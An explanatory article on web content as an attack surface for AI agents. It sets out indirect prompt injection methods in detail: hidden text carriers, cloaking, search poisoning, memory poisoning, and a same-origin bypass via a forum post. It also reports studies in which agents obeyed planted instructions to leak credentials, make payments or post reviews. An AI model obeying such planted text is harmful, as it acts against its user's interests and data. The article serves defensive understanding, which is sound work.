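# Web content as an attack surface for AI agents

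## How an AI agent reads a web page and acts on it

A web agent uses a large language model to carry out a user's task by reading web pages and acting on them. It can click links, fill in forms, send messages and, in some cases, make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category chatbots that search the web, browsers that navigate on their own, and narrow tools that watch a page for changes or collect product data from shops. All of these systems feed text written by strangers into a language model, and the model's output determines what the system does next. A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed it input. For a web agent, that includes every page it might open.

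### The loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out what a garden-waste collection costs and to sign up for it. The agent's software first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), a prompt in a commercial product contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the tools the model may call. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to open the council's website. Ordinary code fetches the page and converts it into a page representation, a form the model can take in. The software adds that representation to the prompt, and the model produces its next action, perhaps a click on "Subscribe". The click changes the page or loads a new one, the software reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

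The model acts on the browser only through other software, by issuing short structured commands. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, gives the example of a command to type some text into element 39. The software matches the number to a field on the page.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes the input one such model receives at each step. The input begins with four labelled lines that give the user's goal, the last action, any error it caused, and the current web address. The content of the page follows, so the user's goal and text written by a stranger appear a few lines apart in the same document.

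Text from a web page may stay in the model's input after the agent moves on to other pages. Vardanyan describes some agents that keep every earlier page in the prompt and others that compress the history. Some agents also write notes to a memory that outlasts the task. If the software keeps the text, a sentence from the second page can still be in the input when the model chooses its tenth action.

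### Four page representations

The simplest representation is plain text. A program called an extractor keeps the words in the page's HTML and discards the markup, which defines the page's structure. The result is short and takes little compute to process. But the extractor also discards the styling, so the model can't tell whether the page's author hid a sentence from human readers. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed planted instructions most often when they received pages in this form.

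Passing the HTML itself to the model preserves far more, including comments, metadata, attributes and blocks that never appear on screen. However, HTML is very long. In an example from Vardanyan, a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines. Developers therefore prune the HTML. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) describes several methods, including fixed rules that remove script and metadata tags, scores for each element's relevance to the task, and a second language model that helps choose what to keep.

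A third option is an outline of the page's elements. Browsers already maintain one, the accessibility tree, for the screen readers that blind people use. It lists headings, links, buttons and text boxes with their labels. Vardanyan's weight field appears as two entries, a heading and a text box. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, presents a Wikipedia home page this way, as a numbered list of links with tags such as "clickable" and "visible". The filter determines which elements the outline includes. The software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* drops anything off-screen, covered by another element or set not to display. Outlines fail on badly made pages, where a button may have no label.

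The last form is a screenshot, which comes closest to what a person sees. Most text that a page hides from people therefore does not reach the model, but words inside images do. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find a button further down the page. It also has trouble with small targets. Vardanyan reports that vision models often miss the right day in a calendar whose cells measure 24 pixels.

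Products favour different forms. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google as screenshot readers, the open-source framework Browser Use as an HTML reader, and the browsing component of the AutoGen framework as an outline reader. Many systems mix forms. Vardanyan recommends an outline with occasional screenshots, since each covers gaps in the other. However, a mixed system takes in any planted text that either form lets through.

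*Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, completed more tasks when given a page's HTML than when given an outline of it, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. If that holds generally, developers of the most capable agents have a performance incentive to use HTML, the representation with the most text that human visitors don't see.

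### Instructions and data in one sequence

However the page is represented, the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's rules and the user's request. Tokens are the small units into which software splits a model's input. The model responds by continuing the sequence.

Older technologies had a similar weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that the problem lasted until a redesign in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this in a similar way, by sending commands and user input to the database separately. David C, in *Prompt injection is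 not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they only predict the next token and do not process instructions and data differently.

Developers use special tags to mark whether text came from the developer, the user or a tool. Web pages arrive inside the tool tags, and the model should treat text there as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

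The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With the correct tags, the probe gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. With no tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again and the probability of "user" was just 2%, so the style of the text had overridden its label. These results come from one open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. The measure also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most.

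Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to show that no amount of training can remove the weakness entirely. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "should" gets the same initial vector whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one vector from inside the model and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

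P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors lie. It equals 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they are distributed identically. Any overlap leaves some error.

The formula is standard statistics, so the argument depends on the overlap. The overlap is obvious for the initial vectors. Pant and colleagues assume it persists deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text and its tags. The probe results of Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible, but the proof comes from a preprint by independent researchers. Even if the proof is sound, it rules out only a perfect guarantee and does not estimate how often an attack will work. It also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to those in which something outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead.

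Labels and warnings are still worth having. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read, to make it do what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening model to approve it.

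An indirect injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and types prompts to get a model past its own rules. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, and may have asked only for a summary. The attacker needs only a place to put text that the agent will read, not access to the user's account or to the agent.

Rijo dates the first private report of prompt injection to May 2022, when the company Preamble disclosed it to OpenAI, and the term itself to a post by the developer Simon Willison that September. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic description of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an application that retrieves documents lets outsiders write part of its prompt, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They also catalogued the ways to deliver such text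 and the harms that could follow. One demonstration used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them.

### A test page about bin collections

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) shows each stage in a small example. In September 2026, Saxton put up a fake council page about bin collections. It listed an annual charge of £52, a charge of £40 for a second bin, and collections on Tuesdays in the north of the district and Thursdays in the south. He planted six instructions for AI assistants in the page. One was to tell the user that the subscription was free. The others were to write a file, run a command, create a task, start another agent, and email his configuration files to an outside address.

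Each of the six instructions had a different carrier, the part of the page that holds the planted text. Saxton's system read the page through a text extractor, which removed two of the instructions before they reached the model. The extractor keeps only text nodes, the pieces of HTML that hold ordinary wording, so it dropped the instruction in a comment and the one in an image's alternative text. The other four reached the model because the extractor ignores styling and therefore keeps text that is set not to display or is white on a white background. A human visitor saw a charge of £52, while the model received both that charge and, further down the page, a request to say that the service was free.

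The plain-text column below shows Saxton's result. The other columns are based on how software normally builds each representation, and a different filter could change them.

| Carrier | Plain text | Full HTML | Outline | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | no | yes | no | no |
| Block set not to display | yes | yes | usually no | no |
| White text on white | yes | yes | yes | no |
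| Alternative text of an image | no | yes | usually yes | no |
| One-pixel element hidden from screen readers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Visible note to AI assistants | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Saxton then asked about the bins from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, message or agent. His system also has a separate program that blocks risky actions after an agent has read a page, but it had nothing to block.

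Saxton, a practitioner, ran this test on his own home system, using one page and blunt instructions that had little to do with bins. The test clearly shows how hidden text reaches a model, but it is weak evidence of how often models resist such text. Saxton does not rely on the refusals, because the next page will use different wording.

### Three settings

Evidence about these attacks comes from systems with very different powers. Search and summary tools read pages and write an answer, so the most direct harm is a false answer, such as that a bin collection is free. In 5,200 controlled trials of this kind of use, Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages. They warn that the results do not measure the compromise of a complete agent. Even a chat assistant may have data to leak. Willison (2026) notes that Claude's ordinary chat holds memories of past conversations and can open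 web addresses, and an address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Anthropic lets Claude open only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a hole in that design.

AI browsers are browsers, or browser extensions, with a built-in web agent that can use the accounts the user is already logged in to. Examples include Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, both from 2025, and Anthropic's extension Claude for Chrome. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer et al., 2026) distinguishes agents that run as extensions, as local programs and in the cloud, but finds that they all share a basic design in which untrusted page content goes straight to the model that directs the next action. In an AI browser, that action can be sending an email from the user's own mailbox.

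Other agents can write and run code or make payments, and they may not look like browsers. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how, in 2026, a researcher took over Anthropic's coding agent by asking it to summarise a web page. The agent was in a mode that lets it choose and run tools without approval. Summary tools handle the same request every day, but they don't have access to a command line.

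## Why the risk moves to the content of pages

The web's established defences protect servers and people. Attackers who target servers try to make them run code or reveal data, for example by SQL injection. Site operators respond by patching their software and checking what visitors submit. Attackers who target people usually use phishing, in which a fake page collects a password. Browsers warn users about known phishing sites and keep each site's code from accessing other sites' data.

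All of this treats the wording of a page as fairly harmless, because a sentence may mislead a reader but can't operate the reader's browser. With a web agent, anyone who can put words on a page may be able to influence what happens in the user's accounts. The risk depends on whether the browser's existing protections still hold and whether attackers can make money from it.

### A forum page and a bank

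The main barrier between websites is the same-origin policy. An origin combines a scheme (such as https), a host name and a port number. When a script on one page requests data belonging to another page, the browser compares the two origins and blocks the request unless all three parts match (Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026). The http and https versions of the same page fail this check because their schemes differ.

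Suppose a user is logged in to a bank's website in one tab and has a hobby forum open in another. If a script on the forum page tries to read the account balance, the browser blocks it because the two sites have different origins. The user can still copy the balance and paste it into a forum post, because the same-origin policy covers only transfers that software makes without the user's involvement.

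Now suppose the user asks an agent to summarise a forum thread. One post contains instructions for AI assistants to open the bank's site, copy the recent transactions and post them as a reply. If the model complies, the agent opens the bank's site, where the user is already logged in, reads the transactions through the normal interface and posts them in the forum thread. The browser doesn't block this because no script from the forum has requested the bank's data.

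The agent may not need to visit the bank during the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that if the bank's page is still in the model's input from earlier, an attacker can use a planted instruction to request that data. Data can also leak without an attacker. If one site displays another inside a frame, an agent asked to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box may copy the framed site's data into the outer site. Wang and colleagues tested five AI browsers and six models, mostly on synthetic pages, and report consistent violations across them. Their remedy adapts the policy to agents by tracking where data came from and asking the user before it moves to another site.

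### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and an outsider who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the case of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it.

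Browsers have been confused deputies before, in cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser automatically attaches the cookie that proves the visitor is logged in. Many websites now reject such requests by requiring a secret token that only their own pages contain. This defence doesn't stop an agent, because the agent loads the bank's own page and submits the real form, including the token.

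National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* notes that an agent using a customer's password looks the same as the customer to a bank's systems and has the same permissions. Maynard, in *이미 사이트에서 활동하고 있는 사일런트 에이전트*, a Korean-language post for the web security company Akamai, makes the same point about newer consumer agents such as Meta's Muse and Instinct. They enter a session with credentials the customer supplied, and nothing in their requests looks like a break-in. Maynard also reports that an early tester of Instinct planted a command in an email and saw the agent follow it.

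### Three conditions for data theft

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent can leak a user's data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. In the forum example, the bank account supplies the private data, the post is the untrusted content and the reply box lets the agent send the data out.

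An attacker can use instructions in a web page to steal a user's private data only if the agent can access the user's accounts or files, read content the attacker wrote, and send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. An AI browser has all three by design, because people want it to use their accounts on the open web.

Stopping data from leaving is particularly hard. Willison points out that data can leak through a web address the agent opens, an image it loads, or a link it gives the user to click. Vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the particular route that the data took. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI programming tool. Instructions in one-pixel type on a web page led the tool to collect credentials and code from the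 user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site with its own browsing agent.

Theft is possible when the three conditions hold, but they don't show how often an attempt succeeds. Willison's claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent is a separate, empirical one, and results vary widely between models. The conditions also cover only data theft. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam page that told agents to buy a $3 developer licence. Untrusted content and the ability to pay are enough for this attack, which harms the user without revealing anything private.

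### What an attacker can expect to gain

An attacker doesn't need every agent to comply. The expected gain from a planted instruction is roughly

expected gain = (agents reached × success rate × gain per success) − cost

where the success rate is the share of those agents that do what the attacker wants. The figures in this table are invented to show how the terms interact.

| Invented scenario | Agents reached | Success rate | Gain per success | Cost | Expected gain |
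|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 0.5% | $40 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Models resist better | 20,000 | 0.1% | $40 | $1,500 | −$700 |
| Models resist better, but ten times as many agents arrive | 200,000 | 0.1% | $40 | $1,500 | $6,500 |

In the first row, 100 successes bring in $4,000, and the attacker breaks even at a success rate of about 0.19%. In the second row, better models make the attack unprofitable. In the third, growth in the number of agents more than cancels that improvement.

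This is one reason to be wary of filters that catch most attacks. Willison objects to products that advertise a 95% detection rate, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If an instruction would work on one agent in ten without a filter, a filter that stops 95% of those successes lowers the success rate to 0.5%. The attack is profitable at that rate, as the first row shows.

Writing the text costs almost nothing, so attackers probably spend most of their money getting agents to open the page. The scammers in Zscaler's report stuffed pages with keywords to move them up the search results. An attacker can avoid some of that work by posting on a forum or shop that agents already visit. The gain per success matters just as much. At $3 per payment, the hypothetical attacker would need 500 payments to recover $1,500, or one payment each from 2.5% of the agents in the first row.

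Defences can reduce different terms in the formula. Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers the success rate, while a spending limit lowers the gain per success. However, an average success rate doesn't show how similar agents are. Thousands of users may run the same model with the same software, so a wording that works on one agent may work on most of them until the vendor changes the model or the software.

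### How common agentic browsing is

The newest traffic data come from companies that sell bot-detection tools to websites. These companies count requests or visits to their customers' sites, not people who use agents, and they have a commercial interest in the subject.

HUMAN Security, one of these companies, saw about eight times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, made 59% of the October requests, and OpenAI's agents made about 30%. About 85% of requests went to product and search pages and only 1.9% to checkout and payment pages.

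Checkout and payment requests are a small share of the total, but their number is growing. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) put them at 2.1% of requests in August, so their number rose roughly sevenfold in two months. User-account pages received 7.1% of the August requests and financial services only 0.4%, so the bank in the forum example is a less typical destination than a shop.

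Cequence, another security company, found more of the risky activity. In November, 13% of visits by the established agents it tracked involved signing in, booking, buying, managing an account or paying, up from 1.4% in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. The share rose partly because read-only visits fell, but the number of visits that took action also grew by 240%. Cequence's figures are compatible with HUMAN's because a visit may include dozens of page loads and only one login.

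Agents are also making more purchases. Forter screens online orders for fraud, and its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order over the 2026 season was $218. Agents probably placed very few orders in 2025, which would make the multiple large even if their share of shopping is still small.

Agents also account for much less of the web's traffic than some headlines suggest. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* says that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose it identifies are for AI training. Training crawlers don't hold a user's bank login that an attacker could misuse. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, citing earlier HUMAN data, puts agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Their share has probably grown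 since, given the later increases.

### AI browsers on offer in December 2026

HUMAN Security confirms that OpenAI closed ChatGPT Atlas on 9 August 2026, the date given in OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI moved Atlas's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app, which has its own browser, and into a Chrome extension. ChatGPT's agents can also use a browser on OpenAI's servers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*. Research on Atlas therefore describes a discontinued product, although the underlying design survives elsewhere.

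Google's equivalent is auto browse, a Chrome feature. It can sign in to websites through Google's password manager but needs the user's permission to place an order, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Launching AI Assistant on Chrome That Can Browse Web*. At first only subscribers to Google's more expensive AI plans could use it. In December 2026 Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to McNeal (2026), *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. Chrome matters because it has a 65% market share, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google introduce introduce una dintre cele mai așteptate funcții în browser-ul Chrome*, though most of its users don't pay for an AI plan.

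Dedicated AI browsers are losing ground to agents from companies whose products people already use. Perplexity's Comet fell from 41% of agent requests in HUMAN's data in August to 3.6% in October, though it and Anthropic's Chrome extension were both still generating traffic that month. Știrile ProTV also listed Opera Neon, Norton Neo, Dia and the open-source BrowserOS among the alternatives in early 2026, and Microsoft has added AI features to Edge. Muse and Instinct run in the cloud, and Instinct keeps the user's credentials there, so moving the browser to the cloud does not remove the confused deputy problem.

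### How much of this is new

Page content was dangerous long before AI agents existed. Malicious adverts have sent people to scams and infected their computers. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a page, and the code runs in visitors' browsers. Wang and colleagues explain that this code runs under the victim site's own origin, so it can read that site's data without breaking the same-origin policy.

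Those technical attacks depend on code, however, which websites and browsers can restrict. A forum can convert every post into plain text before displaying it, and a browser can confine an advert to a frame with few permissions. A planted instruction may be an ordinary English sentence, which neither measure removes, so a forum that handles posts perfectly by older standards can still deliver the attack. Agents therefore widen the range of harmful content to include text that could previously do harm only by deceiving a human reader.

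Attackers still target servers and people, so the risk from page content adds to the older risks. Cequence recorded bots that used the names of AI agents as cover while searching websites for configuration files, keys and administrator consoles. These visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May 2026 to about 1,450 a day at their peak in October. The licence scam that Zscaler described showed human developers the same payment options it offered to agents, so a single page can target both people and agents.

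It is less clear whether agents are easier to fool than the people they replace. Zscaler tried the licence scam on 26 models, and 22 of them did not pay, although the agent had a payment tool with no spending limit. Saxton's home system likewise ignored every instruction on his bin-collection page. Zscaler did not test its page on a comparable group of people, so its results can't show whether people or agents are easier to fool. A person would also never have seen the hidden text. Even an agent that resists more reliably than its user could cause greater total losses if it opens far more pages.

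### Who bears the loss

In October 2026 several large American banks began to set rules for customers' use of AI agents. JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, according to National Law Review. Wells Fargo did not block agents outright, but under its terms from 24 November customers use them at their own risk and are treated as having authorised every transaction an agent starts. JPMorgan's updated agreement also treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own. National Law Review dates that agreement to 1 January 2027, while More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* says it took effect on 27 October 2026.

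Agent developers also pass risk on to users. Maynard notes that Instinct's terms appoint it as the user's agent for legally binding transactions. Its privacy policy lists unintended payments and manipulation through hidden commands among the risks of using the service.

The banks' rules do not show that hijacked agents have already cost customers much money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* cautions that the reports behind the restrictions do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks agents from moving client money 10 to 20 times a week. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle savings to accounts that pay more interest. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

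EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* points out that existing consumer protections for unauthorised electronic transfers may still apply, so a warning in a bank's contract does not automatically make the customer liable. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, identifies Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, as central to what happens when a customer shares a password. The rule is hard to apply because the customer authorised the agent but not the payment that a stranger's text induced it to make. In October 2026, IBTimes UK described responsibility for unintended agent payments as unresolved. Bank of America's chief executive said that month that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure a human authorises any money leaving an account.

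## The kinds of attack that web content makes possible

An attacker can use a web page to make an agent send an unintended payment, reveal private data, recommend a product or store a false entry in its memory. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts these attacks into six categories according to the part of the agent they act on. The paper uses the word "trap" for any content built to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent.

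The table lists the six categories and the strength of the evidence for each. "Observed" means someone has found attempts outside a test, whether or not they worked. "Demonstrated" means researchers have made the attack work in a test.

| Category | What it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception: what reaches the model | Hidden text observed; cloaking and altered images demonstrated |
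| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Demonstrated; hard to tell from marketing on live pages |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Attempts observed; success demonstrated |
| Behavioural control | Actions | Attempts observed; success demonstrated |
| Systemic | Interactions between agents | Mostly conjecture; some parts demonstrated |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | Mostly conjecture; some early evidence |

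According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. That claim is stronger than the paper's, which describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop categories as more theoretical. The evidence in the paper fits its own description better, since several of the systemic examples come from stock markets and traffic apps and involve no language model.

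### Forbidden actions and corrupted answers

For someone designing a defence, the result of an attack matters as much as the part of the agent it acts on. Some attacks make the agent do something the user did not authorise, such as sending a file to a stranger. Others only make its answer false or slanted.

Saxton's page about bin collections contained both kinds of attack. Five of its six planted instructions were for actions, such as sending an email. To obey them, a model would have had to make tool calls, which ordinary code can inspect and refuse, whatever the model's reasons for making them. The sixth instruction was to say, falsely, that the subscription was free. A model could have obeyed it just by answering the user's question about the price, so a program that checks actions would have had nothing to stop.

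Some attacks fall between these two cases. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoginTrap* that an attacker may change only one detail of a legitimate action. If a user asks an agent to buy the best phone case under $20 and a planted claim changes which case the agent buys, the user still authorised a purchase. A spending limit caps the loss but can't detect that the agent chose the wrong case.

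### Text that people don't see

Content injection exploits the difference between the page a person sees and the data that the agent's software passes to the model. The user, the site's owner and its moderators can therefore all look at the page without noticing anything wrong.

Saxton's test page hid text in several ways, including in a comment and in white text, but there are others. An attacker can position a sentence thousands of pixels off the left edge of the screen, where no visitor will see it, or put it in an accessibility label, which agents that read an outline of the page usually receive. Many shops also publish structured metadata, which search engines use but shoppers never see. It is a block of machine-readable facts such as a product's name, price and rating.

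HTTP headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page. Browsers process them without showing them to the user. Text in a header reaches the model only if the agent's software passes on the server's whole response, as a coding agent might when it fetches a page from the command line.

Fonts can hide text too. A font file maps each character code to a shape on the screen. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiong and others in which malicious fonts changed that mapping, so the codes spelled an instruction while the screen showed something else. Software that reads the page's text receives the codes, but an agent that works from screenshots would see the same shapes as a person.

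Images can carry instructions in two ways, which Franklin and colleagues group together as steganography. The traditional method stores a message in the least significant bits of an image's colour values, where the change is too small to see. The message has no effect until a program extracts it, so the attacker also needs the agent to run such a program. The second method alters the pixels so that they directly influence a model that takes images as input. In a 2023 experiment by Bagdasaryan and others, a user asked a harmless question about an altered image, and the model followed an instruction encoded in the alterations. The second method is the greater concern for ordinary browsing because the agent only has to process the image.

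Converting a document from one format to another can also expose hidden text to a model. Keuper showed in 2025 that researchers can hide text addressed to AI reviewers in their papers by making it white or tiny. Converting the PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format, keeps the text but removes the colour and size that hid it. The models then recommended acceptance more often. This attack corrupts the model's answer to get the attacker a better review.

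Attackers often don't need to hide their instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, because outsiders can write in many places on them, such as reviews, comments, posts and profile biographies. An instruction in the four-hundredth review of a kettle is visible to anyone, but few shoppers will read that far. The attacker also benefits from the site's reputation, because a rule that confines an agent to well-known sites would still let it open the page.

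### Cloaking

In cloaking, a server tries to work out who is visiting and sends agents a different version of the page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes three established ways to identify visitors. The server can read the name the visiting program gives, compare the program's network address with a list, or check whether the program runs JavaScript, which some crawlers don't.

In Zychlinski's attack, a script on the site checks the visitor's browser settings, network address and behaviour, as well as traces left by automation software. If together these suggest an AI agent, the server returns a page that looks the same as the normal one but contains planted instructions. According to Franklin and colleagues, the instructions could be to send out environment variables, settings where developers often store passwords and keys.

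Cloaking makes attacks harder to investigate. A user who grows suspicious and opens the address in an ordinary browser will get the harmless version, and so will a security scanner, unless it resembles an agent closely enough to trigger the attack. Franklin and colleagues also point out that a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help attackers target them. This is a real drawback, although honest websites would benefit from knowing which visitors are agents.

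### Search poisoning

Planted text has no effect until an agent reads it. Search poisoning means manipulating search results to bring visitors to a chosen page, and criminals used it against people long before AI agents existed. Microsoft (2026) lists links, hashtags, citations and social media posts among the usual techniques. These are meant to make the search engine rate a page as relevant and popular.

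The same techniques work when an agent does the searching. The model turns the user's request into a search query, and the agent opens some of the results. An attacker can guess what agents will search for and build a page around those words, as the operators of the $3 developer-licence scam did. An obscure query probably suits the attacker best, because few legitimate pages compete for it.

Search poisoning also works well with cloaking. The server can send the search engine's crawler a page written to rank highly and send the agent a page containing instructions. Franklin and colleagues start with an agent that has already reached the trap, so none of their six categories covers search poisoning.

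### False facts and slanted wording

Semantic manipulation affects a model's conclusions without giving it an obvious command. For example, an attacker could write in ordinary visible text on a fake council page that garden-waste collection is free, and a filter that looks for instructions would find none.

A subtler attack uses slanted wording. Franklin and colleagues give the example of calling a product "the industry-standard solution". A model that summarises several pages full of such phrases may repeat their tone in its answer, giving the seller a recommendation that appears to come from a neutral assistant. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which models judged the same text differently after researchers changed only the name of its author. They also cite an experiment in which AI shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories.

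These experiments show that irrelevant context can change a model's output. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the researchers controlled what each model read, whereas a real attacker's page competes with other pages. Calling a product the industry standard is also routine marketing, so a scan of the web could count such phrases but couldn't show which writers meant to influence an AI system.

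False facts fall under a different heading in the taxonomy, cognitive state traps, when an attacker plants them in a collection of documents that an AI system searches. Such a system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can post a document where the software that builds the collection will gather it, or upload one to a company's shared wiki. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which a handful of carefully written documents in a large collection changed the answers to chosen questions. For an agent that searches the live web, the collection is the web, and it is hard to see why the same false statement should count as an attack on memory rather than on reasoning.

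The semantic category has two other parts. One covers attempts to get past a second model that checks the first model's work, for example by describing a phishing message as a security exercise. The other, "persona hyperstition", is a feedback loop in which online descriptions of a model's personality enter its training data or search results and shape how it behaves. Franklin and colleagues say this arguably affected xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025. Persona hyperstition is a doubtful fit for a list of attacks, since the loop could start without anyone intending harm.

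### Text that acts in a later session

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into the notes an agent keeps between sessions, where it can influence tasks long after the agent has left the page.

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online shopping. A user asks an agent to buy a Batman-themed cover for an Xbox controller. A seller has planted an instruction in a product page, worded to apply only on a different website. The agent completes the purchase normally and saves a record of everything it saw. Days later, the user asks it to research games on Reddit. The software retrieves the shopping record because that record also concerns gaming, which puts the planted instruction back into the model's input. The agent then posts a glowing review of the seller's product.

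The delay can defeat a common safeguard, which is to limit an agent to the sites it needs for its current task. An instruction to post on Reddit would fail during the shopping task because the agent can't open Reddit then. But the instruction is still in the agent's memory when it starts the Reddit task, and by then it has permission to post.

Zou and colleagues tested about 280 pairs of tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a classified-adverts site. The planted instruction succeeded much more often when the agent was having trouble operating the site. With GPT-5-mini, one version of the attack worked in 3.6% of runs normally and in 32.5% when the researchers made clicks fail, reversed scrolling and garbled typed text. However, they paired tasks on related subjects and prepared the poisoned memory records themselves. The results therefore show how a model behaves once a poisoned memory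 is in its context, and a real attacker would first have to get that memory stored and retrieved.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, examine the storage step. They identify four ways in which an agent comes to write something down:

- It obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- It follows a standing rule from its developer to save useful information.
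- It condenses a long conversation when the model's input fills up.
- It turns a completed task into a procedure for reuse.

Attackers can plant content in an agent's memory in several ways. Repeating a claim across several sources makes it look important, so it is more likely to be kept when the software summarises the conversation. A made-up account of a successful task may lead the agent to copy the method later. If a false fact resembles useful background, the attacker doesn't need to include an instruction to save it, because the developer has already told the model to save such facts. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and report that attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average, counting an attack as successful if the planted content, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in memory. Existing defences against prompt injection gave incomplete protection, since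 many look for the wording of a command.

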